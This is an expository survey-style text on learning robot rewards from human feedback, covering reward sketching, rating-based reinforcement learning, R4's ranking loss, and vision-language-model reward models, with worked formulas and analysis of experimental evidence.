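When a person rates or compares whole clips, the program still has to work out which moments earned the answer. At DeepMind, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Data-Driven Robotics*, had people grade every moment of an attempt instead. They used one robot arm with a two-finger gripper, working over a basket 35 cm square. The main tasks were to lift a green object, to stack it on a red one and to pull up a piece of cloth. For each task, the procedure was:

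1. An operator demonstrates the task by steering the robot remotely.
2. People draw a curve of progress over time, called a reward sketch, for these demonstrations and for some older episodes.
3. A program fits a reward model to the sketches.
4. The reward model scores every recording in a large store, including episodes recorded for other tasks.
5. A policy learns from the scored recordings without any new trials (offline reinforcement learning).
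6. The robot tries out the policy, and the new episodes go into the store.

### Drawing progress under a video

The annotator moves the mouse over a box below the video. The horizontal position selects the frame, and the height records how close the robot is to finishing the task, from 0 to 1. A green band at the top marks frames where the task is complete. If the task is to stack a green object on a red one, the curve might rise as the gripper closes on the green object, fall if the object slips, and enter the green band once the object rests on the red one.

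Cabi and colleagues say one person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way, and a newer measurement makes that believable. In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 12 people annotate 100 robot trajectories, and scoring progress with numbers took 2.6 minutes per minute of video. The DeepMind robot ran at ten steps a second, so the same pace would give about 230 labels a minute. A full 20-second episode would take just under a minute to sketch.

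### Fitting one model to different people's curves

Annotators largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better than others, but often differed in the overall scale of their curves. Cabi and colleagues give no figures for either. Because the scales differed, they train the model only to rank pairs of frames from the same episode in the same order as the annotator did, not to reproduce the heights of the curve.

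Let s(x) be the height of the sketch at frame x and r(x) the reward that the model predicts. If frame b is more than 0.2 higher than frame a in the sketch, the loss is

L_rank = max(0, r(a) − r(b) + 0.1)

The loss is zero once the model scores b at least 0.1 above a. Suppose one annotator draws a grasp at 0.2 and the lift that follows at 0.5, while another draws them at 0.4 and 0.8. If the model predicts 0.40 and 0.45, the loss is 0.05 for both annotators. Differences in strictness and slow drift cancel, as they do when someone compares two attempts. But they don't cancel completely, because the 0.2 margin applies to each person's own scale. An annotator who draws the same moments at 0.30 and 0.45, less than 0.2 apart, contributes nothing to the ranking loss from that pair.

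A second loss deals with success:

L_success = max(0, 0.9 − r(x)) if s(x) > 0.85

L_success = max(0, r(x) − 0.7) if s(x) < 0.85

The success loss, L_success, pushes the predicted reward up to at least 0.9 for successful frames and down to at most 0.7 for all others. The program minimises L_rank + 10 L_success, which gives the success loss ten times the weight of the ranking loss. The success loss supplies the absolute level that comparisons lack. It is also the only direct link between episodes, because both frames in a ranking pair come from the same episode. Neither loss directly requires a higher reward for nearly stacking the object in one episode than for never touching it in another. The model has to learn this from episodes that contain both kinds of moment.

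### Scoring everything the robot has done

The store held about 41,000 episodes (208 hours) with three coloured objects and another 41,200 (215 hours) with a soft ball, a rope and a cloth. They included demonstrations, attempts by earlier policies and recordings of a scripted program that moved the gripper to random places and opened and closed it at random. People sketched only a small share of them:

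| Task | Episodes sketched | Share of the recordings with those objects |
|---|---|---|
| Lift green object | 894 | 2.2% |
| Stack green on red | 1,201 | 2.9% |
| Pull up cloth | 585 | 1.4% |

The policy then learned through an actor-critic method similar to D4PG, whose critic predicts the distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. Most of the store has little to do with any one task, so the program drew 25% of each training batch from the task's own episodes and 75% from the whole store.

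The first reward models gave high rewards to some unwanted behaviour, and the policies exploited these errors, which Cabi and colleagues call "delusions". An annotator then sketched rewards for some of these episodes, the program refitted the reward model, and a new policy trained on the corrected scores. This usually took two or three rounds. The abstract of the published version, *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2020), describes the learning as "completely off-line", which is true of each policy's training, but the project also relied on new trials between rounds. The stored data includes 67 hours of stacking alone.

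### Success rates

Cabi and colleagues tested lifting and stacking from ten starting positions in each of three conditions: familiar objects, a harder mix of less common ones, and green objects the robot had never seen. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

| Training | Lift: familiar | Lift: hard | Lift: unseen | Stack: familiar | Stack: hard | Stack: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
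| Full method | 8 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Without the random movements | 8 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the task's own recordings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Critic that predicts only the average | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Without recordings from other tasks, the total falls from 35 successes in 60 trials to one, even though the lifting policy still had 39 hours of its own recordings. Cabi and colleagues attribute the better result to the diversity of the full set of recordings. Plausibly, a critic may overrate actions that its recordings rarely show, and offline training includes no new trials to correct it. But removing the other tasks also removed about four fifths of the lifting policy's data, so the test can't separate the effect of diversity from that of quantity. Removing the random movements made a smaller difference (28 successes instead of 35), which could be chance.

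With the cloth, the robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials from random starting arrangements.

The researchers also taught a robot to insert a USB plug, but it learned through live practice and did not use stored recordings. People sketched rewards for 100 demonstrations and about 65 more episodes during training, and the robot's success rate passed 80% within eight hours. This is good evidence that a reward model can learn a precise task from fewer than 200 sketches, but the experiment didn't test the reuse of old recordings.

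### How far the sketches stretch

At the pace Cao and colleagues measured, sketching 1,201 full episodes would take about 17 hours, while scoring all 208 hours of video by hand would take about 540 hours. The reward model therefore saves a lot of labour, and it saves more as the amount of stored video grows.

The number of labelled frames gives an exaggerated idea of the evidence, however. Those 1,201 episodes contain about 240,000 frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and one misjudgment can affect a whole stretch of the curve. If the errors of any two labels in an episode have correlation ρ, then n labels determine an average only as well as

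n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 200 labels of an episode are worth about 9.6 independent labels. Recording at 20 frames a second would double the number of labels and raise their worth only to 9.8. More episodes, with other objects in other positions, would add far more.

The experiments also reused recordings only between similar tasks. Lifting and stacking involved the same arm, basket and three coloured objects, while the cloth policy learned from a separate set of recordings with deformable objects. A task with new objects would probably need a new set of recordings, new demonstrations and several hundred sketches. Later models that estimate progress for many tasks are meant to avoid repeating this work.

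### One label per frame or one per episode

A person can judge a whole episode much faster than they can sketch it. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of label on four tasks with a simulated arm. Several of these researchers had also worked on reward sketching. The simulator supplied the labels, and each task had about 8,000 recorded episodes, half of them available for training the reward model.

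Episode labels showed only that certain episodes (181 to 371 per task) were successful. The program treated all frames after a fixed time in these episodes as successes and all other frames in the recordings as failures. It then trained two reward models on separate halves of the data and used each to relabel the other's half, over several rounds. Frame labels showed whether the task was complete in each frame, but covered only 16 to 47 episodes. Both approaches led to policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward.

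Frame labels thus worked as well with roughly a sixth to a twelfth as many labelled episodes. Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that frame labels are unnecessary when 200 to 300 successful demonstrations exist, but can help when there are only 20 to 50. On a real robot, producing the larger set of demonstrations may take longer than sketching rewards for a few episodes. The test also used error-free labels, so it doesn't show which kind of label is more affected by rating noise.

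Much of the benefit came from the unlabelled recordings. When the program counted all of their frames as failures, the frame-label method worked about as well with the original number of labels as with eight times as many. Without those recordings, it seldom worked as well, even with eight times as many labels. Counting every unlabelled frame as a failure mislabels some of them, since the unlabelled episodes include successes.

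In their simulations, D4PG failed completely with a learned reward, although it did reasonably well on two tasks with the true reward. Cabi and colleagues had used this type of algorithm successfully on the DeepMind robot. Another algorithm, critic-regularised regression, handled both rewards. It imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that the critic rates highly, so errors in the reward affect it less. The real robot may have avoided D4PG's failure because people had corrected its reward model over several rounds, but neither study tested this.

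Frame-by-frame grades are more useful when success is rare. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples in a simulated 3D world without falling off the edge. Only about ten of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple. When raters gave only the labels "good", "neutral" and "unsafe", the reward model had just those ten examples of success, and the agent ate barely one apple per episode. With sketches, raters also graded the agent's approach to an apple in the other clips, and agents trained on the sketches ate two of the three apples on average.

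Contractors drew 700 of these sketches in ten hours, and performance levelled off after about 250. Rahtz and colleagues found bad sketches by ranking them by training loss, which picks out the sketches the model fits worst. This check takes little effort, but it will also flag a correct sketch of an unusual event.

### When progress makes a poor reward

The apple collector also showed a weakness of progress curves. Contractors drew the reward according to the distance to the nearest apple. Eating the apple ended the reward for being close to it, so the best policy would have been to walk up to an apple and stay there. The researchers had to add a rule by hand that gave a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, a sign that the apple was gone.

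This problem affects stacking less because a completed stack keeps earning a high reward until the episode ends. But a robot can still earn a high reward by stopping just short of completing the stack. Suppose it earns 0.7 per step while holding the object above the stack. If it lets go, it earns 0.9 per step for the rest of the episode if the stack stands and 0.3 if the object falls. A robot that would drop the object more than a third of the time earns more, on average, by continuing to hold it.

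Cabi and colleagues say that sketching is poorly suited to tasks in which speed matters and to tasks that repeat in a cycle, such as walking. Their reward model has no memory and scores each moment separately, so it can't measure how fast an object is moving. A walking robot returns to the same posture with every stride, so a curve that keeps rising would assign different values to nearly identical images. The annotator must also be able to see progress, which is difficult when it depends on contact force.

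### Marking events instead of drawing curves

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), another DeepMind project, used a similar interface to judge players in a virtual world. Raters took a long time to draw graded curves, and their curves were inconsistent with one another. The researchers instead asked them to draw a small spike at the moment of success, which records the outcome and its timing but not partial progress.

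Recent projects record partial progress by marking events. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, reviewers accepted 76% of the direct numerical annotations without changes. When annotators marked only where each subtask ended, acceptance rose to 96% and annotation time fell from 2.6 to 1.1 minutes per minute of video. When they also marked stretches of poor or failed execution, acceptance was 90% and annotation took 1.5 minutes per minute of video. Acceptance meant that an annotation followed the instructions, not necessarily that it was correct.

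A fixed rule then turns the marks into a curve. If a robot assembling a model airplane drops the screw in the seventh of nine subtasks, progress returns to 6/9, because the first six are still complete. The annotator's personal scale no longer matters, but the rule gives every subtask equal weight, however hard it is.

*HELP* (2026) has annotators mark where progress advances, stalls or reverses, though they still assign progress values at those points. In *Event2Reward* (2026), annotators mark stalls, setbacks and recoveries, and the program converts these marks into comparisons between moments of the same trajectory, similar to those in Cabi and colleagues' ranking loss. GPT-5.6 Sol also annotated the recordings, and its main category matched the human one for 88% of 8,146 trajectories. For ordinary successful attempts, *Event2Reward* measures progress by elapsed time. This requires no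 sketched curve, but as Cao and colleagues point out, time advances at the same rate whether a robot is driving in a screw or repeatedly misaligning it.

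## Treating ratings as ordered classes

Reward sketching trains its model mainly on the order of an annotator's grades, and ratings of whole attempts can be treated the same way. If a person rates three grasps "bad", "neutral" and "good", their order is clear, but how much better "good" is than "neutral" is not. Numerical ratings have the same problem, because the step from 1 to 2 may mean more to the rater than the step from 2 to 3. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites research on psychological measurement for the view that people struggle to assign numerical scores but can rank things reliably.

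White and colleagues introduced rating-based reinforcement learning, which treats ratings as ordered classes. The person still judges one clip at a time, but the reward model predicts their rating as a class rather than a score.

### From predicted return to class

The reward model is again a neural network. Training it on a set of rated segments involves four steps:

1. The program adds up the predicted rewards in each segment, with discounting, to get its predicted return.
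2. It rescales these returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. It sorts the segments by rescaled return and sets boundaries between the classes, so that each class contains as many segments as the person put in it.
4. It calculates how probable each class is for each segment, and adjusts the network to make the person's actual ratings more probable.

Suppose a person has rated 100 segments and called 60 bad, 30 neutral and 10 good. The first boundary lies halfway between the 60th and 61st lowest returns, and the second halfway between the 90th and 91st. If a more generous rater called 40 of the same segments good, the second boundary would be lower. Strict and generous raters can therefore lead to the same reward function. But the method uses one set of boundaries for all of a person's ratings, so it does not correct for a rater who becomes stricter during the session. White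 and colleagues list fatigue and inconsistency among the open problems.

For a segment with rescaled return R, the probability of class i is

Qᵢ = exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R − Bⱼ)(R − Bⱼ₊₁))

Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the lower and upper boundaries of the class, and k describes how consistent the rater is. If R lies between the two boundaries, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive. For all the other classes it is negative, which makes the class that contains R the most probable. With boundaries at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and k = 30, the probabilities are:

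| Rescaled return | Bad | Neutral | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1/6 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 93% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 0.4% | 79% | 21% |

A higher k corresponds to fewer expected rating errors. At a return of 0.5, the neutral class has a probability of 47% with k = 5 but almost 100% with k = 100. Someone has to choose k in advance, whereas the robot hand's program estimated the amount of noise from the ratings.

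The formula also affects where returns fall within a class. If the person called a segment neutral, the loss is 0.07 at a return of 0.5 and 0.24 at 0.6, although both are in the neutral range. Training therefore pulls the returns of neutral segments towards the middle of that range. The lowest and highest classes are most probable at the ends of the scale, although White and colleagues say that every class is most probable at its midpoint. In the table, "bad" has a probability of 97% at its midpoint and 99.9% at 0, so training pulls the returns of bad segments towards the bottom of the scale and, by symmetry, those of good segments towards the top.

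### Ratings against comparisons

White and colleagues asked 20 people to teach a simulated robot twice, once with ratings and once with comparisons, in random order. Seven people taught a "cheetah" to run, seven taught a swimmer to swim, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. Each person had half an hour for each method, with a ten-minute break between the two, and the robot kept training afterwards.

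The study tested whether people can give ratings faster than comparisons and whether absolute judgments teach a robot at least as well as relative ones. It did not test whether finer ratings provide more information, because the only two classes were good and bad, so a rating could carry at most one bit, the same as a comparison.

Participants averaged 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. The difference was largest with the cheetah, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating because many pairs looked very similar. However, each comparison covers two clips, so people judged about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, about as long as these volunteers took per rating (4.3 seconds), so practice and screen design may matter as much as the type of question.

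Ratings led to about the same returns as comparisons for the cheetah and higher returns for the swimmer. One person's ratings produced a cheetah that finished with a return below −10, while all the other runs ended above zero, usually above 20. White and colleagues suspect that some participants did not understand the task. Among the best three participants in each task, ratings consistently did better than comparisons, but this is weaker evidence because those people were selected by their results. An expert, one of the authors, got higher returns than the novices with both methods and did better with ratings than with comparisons, though with only one run of each method per task. The hopper had no written reward for backflips, so the researchers watched videos of the best policies and preferred the backflip learned from ratings.

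In the questionnaire, participants described comparing as more demanding and discouraging than rating, and felt they had done the task better with ratings. Yet they liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

Simulated raters give a mixed picture. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, used the standard statistical model for ordered classes, the ordered logit:

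P(class k) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R)

R is the segment's return, F is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and the ψ values are cutpoints between classes. The program learns the cutpoints along with the rewards and doesn't need to rescale the returns. With equal numbers of ratings and comparisons, ratings led to better policies on three control tasks, and comparisons led to better policies on three grid worlds. On a scale where 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward, policies trained from ratings scored 99 and those trained from comparisons scored 74 at swinging up a two-part pendulum, but they scored 41 and 59, respectively, on a grid with a cliff. The better choice depends on the task, even when the raters have no personal habits and don't drift.

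Baur and colleagues also combined ratings with comparisons, demonstrations, and signals to stop the robot. When they added noise to the ratings, policies learned from ratings alone kept 72% of their score on the cliff grid and 51% on another grid, while policies learned from all four kinds of feedback scored 100 on both.

### How many classes to use

More classes can carry more information, but only if the rater can tell them apart. White and colleagues tested two to eight classes on the cheetah, with three runs each. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. They explain that people can't attach a clear meaning to each class when there are too many. But the only rater was a co-author, and three runs per setting are too few to identify the best number between three and seven.

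Human difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because adding classes also worsened results on one task with a simulated rater, which has no such difficulty. For a two-legged walker, more classes improved results, and five or six beat comparisons. For a four-legged robot, two or three classes beat comparisons, but adding more made results worse. White and colleagues suggest that the simulated rater's class boundaries, which divided the possible returns into equal ranges, may have worked poorly for this robot.

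Another difficulty is that the classes fill up unevenly. Most early ratings are "bad", and later most may be "good". White's loss adds up the errors over all rated segments. If 95 of 100 segments are bad, the network can reduce most of the loss by getting those right, and it has only five examples of success to learn from. White and colleagues name this imbalance as a limitation of their method. They also note that it does not try to distinguish between segments in the same class, and suggest starting with ratings, then switching to comparisons for finer differences.

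People don't need to spend many ratings on obvious failures. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 50,000 time steps of random behaviour and gave every step the lowest possible reward without asking anyone. They trained the reward model on these labels first, and let the robot practise briefly before requesting any ratings so that the rater would see new behaviour. In simulated walking and running tasks, as few as 60 numerical ratings from a program led to final performance comparable to training on the true reward. The method assumes that random behaviour is always bad, so any good step in the recording gets a wrong label.

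### Adding numerical targets

White's formula takes the order of the classes into account. In the example above, a segment with a return of 0.6 adds 1.6 to the loss if the person called it good and 5.6 if they called it bad. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) argues that predicting classes throws away useful information, because the loss doesn't reflect that a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1. This is true of ordinary classification, but not of White's formula.

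Their method keeps White's loss and adds a second one, the squared difference between the segment's predicted return and a numerical target. For a segment with rating y, the target is

log(1 + α Σ y)

where the sum counts the rating once per time step and α is 0.5. For a 50-step segment, ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become targets of about 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3. The step from the worst class to the next is therefore about five times as large as the step after it. The logarithm keeps training stable, but it also sets distances between the classes that no rater specified.

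The program combines the two losses with weights that it learns during training:

L = L_class / 2λ₁² + log λ₁ + L_number / 2λ₂² + log λ₂

For a fixed value of L_class, the total loss is lowest when λ₁² = L_class, and the same holds for the other pair. The part with the larger loss at any point in training therefore gets the smaller weight, which stops it from dominating.

In six simulated tasks with two to six classes, the combination consistently did better than White's method. With a suitable number of classes, a robot trained this way even outperformed one trained on the true reward. But the suitable number varied, and finding it by comparing final returns requires knowing the true reward. Each test used 2,000 ratings, which one person would need nearly two and a half hours to give at the volunteers' pace. The results support adding a numerical target as a training technique, but because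 all the ratings were simulated, they are not evidence for the paper's claim that people rate by mixing classification with regression.

*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, also uses the classes to push the policy directly away from behaviour in every class except the highest, and most strongly away from the lowest. Comparisons could not support this, since the worse of two attempts may still be good. With four classes, however, the method pushes the policy away from even "good" attempts, because only "very good" ones are exempt.

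### R4: learning only the order

Kharyal and colleagues take the opposite approach and use only the order of the classes. Their method, R4 (Ranked Return Regression for Reinforcement Learning), trains the reward model as follows:

1. The program groups the rated trajectories by class and draws one at random from each.
2. The reward model predicts the return of each trajectory drawn.
3. The program ranks these returns, with 0 for the lowest.
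4. It subtracts each trajectory's rating from its rank, squares the differences and averages them.
5. It repeats steps 1 to 4 for a total of 64 draws, averages the results and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

Suppose three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and their predicted returns put them at ranks 0, 2 and 1. The model has correctly identified the best one but swapped the other two. The loss is

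[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 2/3

Ordinary ranks are no use for training a neural network, which learns from how the loss responds to small changes in its predictions. If the predicted returns are 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, raising the first to 3.3 leaves every rank the same, so the program can't tell which way to adjust the network. R4 therefore uses the soft ranks that Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*, developed. These take values between whole numbers when returns are close together. In the simplest version, with two trajectories whose returns differ by d, the higher one gets the rank

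½ + d / 2ε, up to a maximum of 1

and the lower one gets 1 minus that. The smoothing strength ε is 1 in R4. A difference of 0.2 gives ranks of 0.6 and 0.4, and any difference of 1 or more gives exactly 1 and 0. With very strong smoothing, all trajectories get nearly the same rank.

With this formula, if the model has two trajectories in the wrong order and their returns differ by more than 1, a small change in the returns again leaves both ranks the same, so that draw does not help correct the mistake. R4 also penalises large rewards, which should help keep the differences small enough for such mistakes to be corrected.

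R4 has no class boundaries, so it doesn't pull the predicted returns in a class towards a midpoint. Predicted returns of 1, 3 and 5 for a bad, a neutral and a good trajectory give a loss of zero, and so do returns of 1, 3 and 50. Two neutral trajectories can have returns of 2.2 and 3.8, as long as the bad ones are clearly lower and the good ones clearly higher, whereas White's loss would pull those two returns together. A model trained with R4 can therefore predict that one neutral grasp was nearly good, for instance because its fingertip forces resembled those of good grasps.

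Drawing one trajectory per class also gives every class the same influence, however few ratings it contains. This reduces the effect of imbalance but makes rare classes sensitive to mistaken ratings. If a person has rated only one trajectory excellent, it appears in all 64 draws, so a mistake in its rating would affect every draw.

### What the guarantee covers

Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4's loss is "complete" and "minimal", meaning that every reward function that ranks all trajectories from a higher class above all those from a lower class reaches the lowest possible loss, and no other reward function does. The rater's true reward function is therefore always among the solutions. White's loss can exclude it, for example if the true returns of all the neutral trajectories lie slightly above the middle of their range.

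The proof assumes that ratings contain no noise, that the network can represent the true reward function, and that the soft sort returns exact ranks. Kharyal and colleagues relax the last assumption and show that the result still holds if each rank is off by less than about 0.41 with four classes, or 0.29 with twelve.

Even under these assumptions, the guarantee does not identify the true reward function, because many functions can rank the same 100 rated attempts correctly but rank an unrated attempt differently. Training the robot on one of them could still lead to bad behaviour.

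The assumption of noise-free ratings rarely holds for people. The crowdworkers who rated the same clips twice changed about a quarter of their good-or-bad answers. If a person calls the same attempt good once and bad once, no reward function can satisfy both ratings, and the theorem no longer says anything useful. Kharyal and colleagues therefore analyse noise separately. For one trajectory, the expected loss is

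(rank − μ)² + variance of the rating

where μ is the average rating the person would give it. The second term doesn't depend on the reward model, so the best rank is the average rating. Suppose a rater calls truly good attempts good (2) 70% of the time and neutral (1) the rest, which averages 1.7. If truly neutral attempts average 1, the order survives, although many individual ratings are wrong.

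Systematic errors can reverse the order. For example, some people gave high ratings to a robot that went through the motions of making tea without a cup, and those ratings would have taught R4 to rank that attempt near the top. The analysis also leaves out the effect of noise on sampling, since a wrong rating changes the class from which the program draws the trajectory.

### Tests with simulated raters

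To isolate the effect of the loss, Kharyal and colleagues trained reward models with R4 and with White's method on the same stored trajectories and simulated ratings. They then trained five robots on each method's rewards. In a reaching task, the average final return was −19.9 with R4 and −39.1 with White's method, where values closer to zero are better. With a running cheetah, the averages were 3,638 for R4 and 1,746 for White's method, but returns varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. The R4 cheetahs learned significantly faster. In a double-pendulum balancing task, both methods reached similar returns, but R4 reached them sooner.

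In a second set of tests, the program collected ratings while the robot was learning. Compared with White's method and three methods that learn from comparisons, R4 had the highest average final return in five of six tasks. In four of those five, its lead over every other method was statistically significant. The largest gap was in teaching a humanoid to stand, where R4 averaged 537 and no other method exceeded about 30. On the two tasks for a four-legged robot, R4 and White's method did about equally well.

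These tests counted one rating as equal to one comparison, which favored ratings because the simulated rater gave more information per rating than a person could. It made no errors and started with 13 to 17 classes, depending on the task. An error-free choice among 16 equally likely classes carries four bits, whereas people in Miller's experiments averaged 2.6 bits.

Having many classes helped separate the early failures, because the classes were narrowest for poor attempts. For the walker, returns of 5 and 15 out of a possible 1,000 fell into different classes. After the first 40 ratings, the program merged some of these classes into broader ones. A version with human raters would let them make fine distinctions between failures at first and drop those distinctions later, as people tend to do anyway when their standards change.

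R4 also performed well with simulated errors. On the pendulum task, Kharyal and colleagues moved a share of the ratings up or down by one class. R4 did about as well with 80% of the ratings changed as White's method did with 10%. But upward and downward errors were equally likely, and R4 should average out that kind of noise, so the test provides little evidence about how R4 handles drift or shared bias.

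More realistic simulated raters exist for comparisons. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for methods that learn from comparisons, includes raters that sometimes choose the wrong clip by accident and raters that give more weight to the end of a clip. A realistic simulated rater for class ratings would also need a personal scale that can change over time.

### Eight people who chose their own scales

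Kharyal and colleagues then tested R4 with eight people, seven of whom rated clips of a reaching arm and six of whom rated clips of a hopping robot. The researchers gave them guidance on what counted as good behaviour and let them practise. Participants could replay clips, skip any they were unsure about and choose how many classes to use. They could also add a class later, such as −1 for a clip worse than any they had rated 0. The reward models for each task used 100 ratings from each person.

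People chose to use 4 to 12 classes, averaging 6.2 for the arm and 6.6 for the hopper. They spread the clips very unevenly across these classes, and some put only one clip in a class.

For each person, the researchers trained five reward models with each method, then trained a robot on each model. With the hopper, R4 led to an average final return of 1,410, compared with 724 for White's method. With the arm, the averages were −27.7 for R4 and −44.6 for White's method. Both differences were significant. The gap between human and simulated ratings was small.

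Part of R4's lead may come from letting participants choose their own scale. Some used up to 12 classes, while White's method worked best with three to seven in its own human test. The free choice is still a practical advantage for R4, because people can rate in whatever way feels natural. The study did not include comparisons, so it can't show how R4 would do against them with human raters, or whether rating is easier than comparing. Participants did report a low workload (2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7), though the first three did not fill in that survey.

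The clips also made the task easier than it would be in practice. They came from robots that had trained on the true reward for 1,000 or 1,500 episodes, so they ranged from early failures to skilled attempts. Someone teaching a new task would not have such a robot. The human study tested whether R4 can learn from real ratings, but not whether a person and a robot can work through the whole loop together.

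Eight people is a small sample, but many methods have had no independent human test. Muslimani and Taylor, who are also two of R4's three authors, surveyed 45 studies of learning from comparisons published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half tested their algorithms on people other than the authors, and of those that did, only 41% included non-experts. By that standard, the human evidence for R4 and White's method is unusually good. The studies by Wu and colleagues on numerical targets and by Baur and colleagues on combined feedback include no human evidence.

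How much this matters depends on how closely simulated raters resemble real ones. In a study where 16 people gave comparisons, Muslimani and Taylor found that their method balanced a pole on a cart about equally well with human and simulated answers. For *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons from a crowd for robots learning to stand, walk and run, and concluded that simulated answers are a good substitute in some circumstances. Policies did better with human feedback early in training and with simulated feedback at the end. Keeping only the examples on which people agreed strongly made no meaningful difference to the policies.

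The choice of rater can also affect some methods more than others. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) tested several methods on both human and simulated comparisons. Two gave similar results with either, while a third did much worse with the simulated comparisons, even though they contained no errors.

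## Reward models trained once for many robot tasks

Every method described so far needs new human ratings or sketches for each new task. Since about 2025, many researchers have tried to avoid this by using a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images or video together with text and outputs text or scores. Given a recording of the robot and a written instruction such as "pull the drawer out", the model scores how well the robot did. Ideally, a person only has to write an instruction for each new task.

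Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, survey 114 methods that use such models to judge robots. Some estimate whether the robot succeeded, how much progress it has made, or which of two attempts was better. Others predict the remaining time or reward, and some combine several of these outputs. The methods vary in how much they still rely on human judgment.

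### ERL-VLM: a model in the rater's place

The smallest change is to keep rating-based learning and replace the rater. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. On simulated tabletop tasks, their method, ERL-VLM, repeats these steps:

1. The program draws a random image from the robot's practice, with the arm removed so that the object is easier to see.
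2. Gemini describes the image with the task in mind.
3. Gemini reads its own description and rates the image, for example as "bad", "average" or "good".
4. The program fits a reward model to the ratings so far, and the robot trains on the predicted rewards.

Gemini gives up to 10,000 ratings per task, which would take a person about 12 hours. As with human raters, the failures in the data come from the robot's own bad attempts. People write the task description and the prompt, but nobody checks the ratings. The reward model still covers only the tasks it was trained on, so each new task needs new ratings from Gemini.

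ERL-VLM keeps White and colleagues' formula for the probability of each class but changes the loss, because Gemini's ratings contain errors. White's loss is −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the class the rater chose. ERL-VLM instead adds up the absolute errors over all the classes, which comes to

2(1 − P)

If P is 50%, White's loss is 0.69 and the new one is 1. If P is 1%, they are 4.6 and 1.98. A rating with a P of 1% therefore counts almost seven times as much as one with a P of 50% under White's loss, but only twice as much under the new one. But correct ratings of unusual segments also lose influence. Luu and colleagues partly make up for this by giving rare classes more weight and putting every class in each training batch. They also tried assuming a fixed 10% error rate, much as Christiano and colleagues had done for human comparisons, but it didn't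 help.

Luu and colleagues measured the noise by having Gemini rate the same expert recordings ten times. Identical images sometimes got different ratings, even at the setting meant to make Gemini's answers repeatable. Counting only "good" and "bad", the ratings matched actual success or failure 90% of the time for sweeping a puck into a hole, 67% for kicking a ball into a goal and 65% for opening a drawer. These figures varied by only about four percentage points between repetitions, so they conclude that the inconsistencies are minor. But if about a third of the ratings are wrong every time, many of the errors must be systematic. Asking Gemini again would not remove these errors, and no loss function can separate a consistent mistake from the intended task.

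The robots still learned well, and ERL-VLM did better than the other methods that rely on vision-language models in six of seven groups of simulated tasks. One of those methods used the same number of queries but had Gemini compare images or segments. It matched ERL-VLM at opening a drawer but learned almost nothing in a simulated kitchen, where it had only about 75 comparisons per task. The kitchen test favoured ratings because a single request returned a rating for every step of a segment, while a comparison returned one answer.

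Luu and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations per task on a real robot arm, had Gemini rate them and trained a policy offline. The robot opened a drawer in 60% of trials, compared with 37% when the reward came only at the end of each demonstration and 23% when the robot copied the demonstrations. The recordings contained no failed attempts by a learning robot, so this test barely measures how well Gemini's ratings separate success from failure on real hardware.

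### RoboReward: one grade for a finished episode

RoboReward is a reward model that needs no further training for a new task. To build it, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3-VL to grade video of a finished episode from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). A 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement, and a 3 means it made good progress but missed a major requirement or several.

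They chose five grades after a test in simulation. Reward models that predicted progress, either in five grades or on a continuous scale, trained robots nearly as well as the true record of success and failure did. A model that predicted only success or failure did clearly worse. Five grades are also easier for people to apply consistently than a continuous scale.

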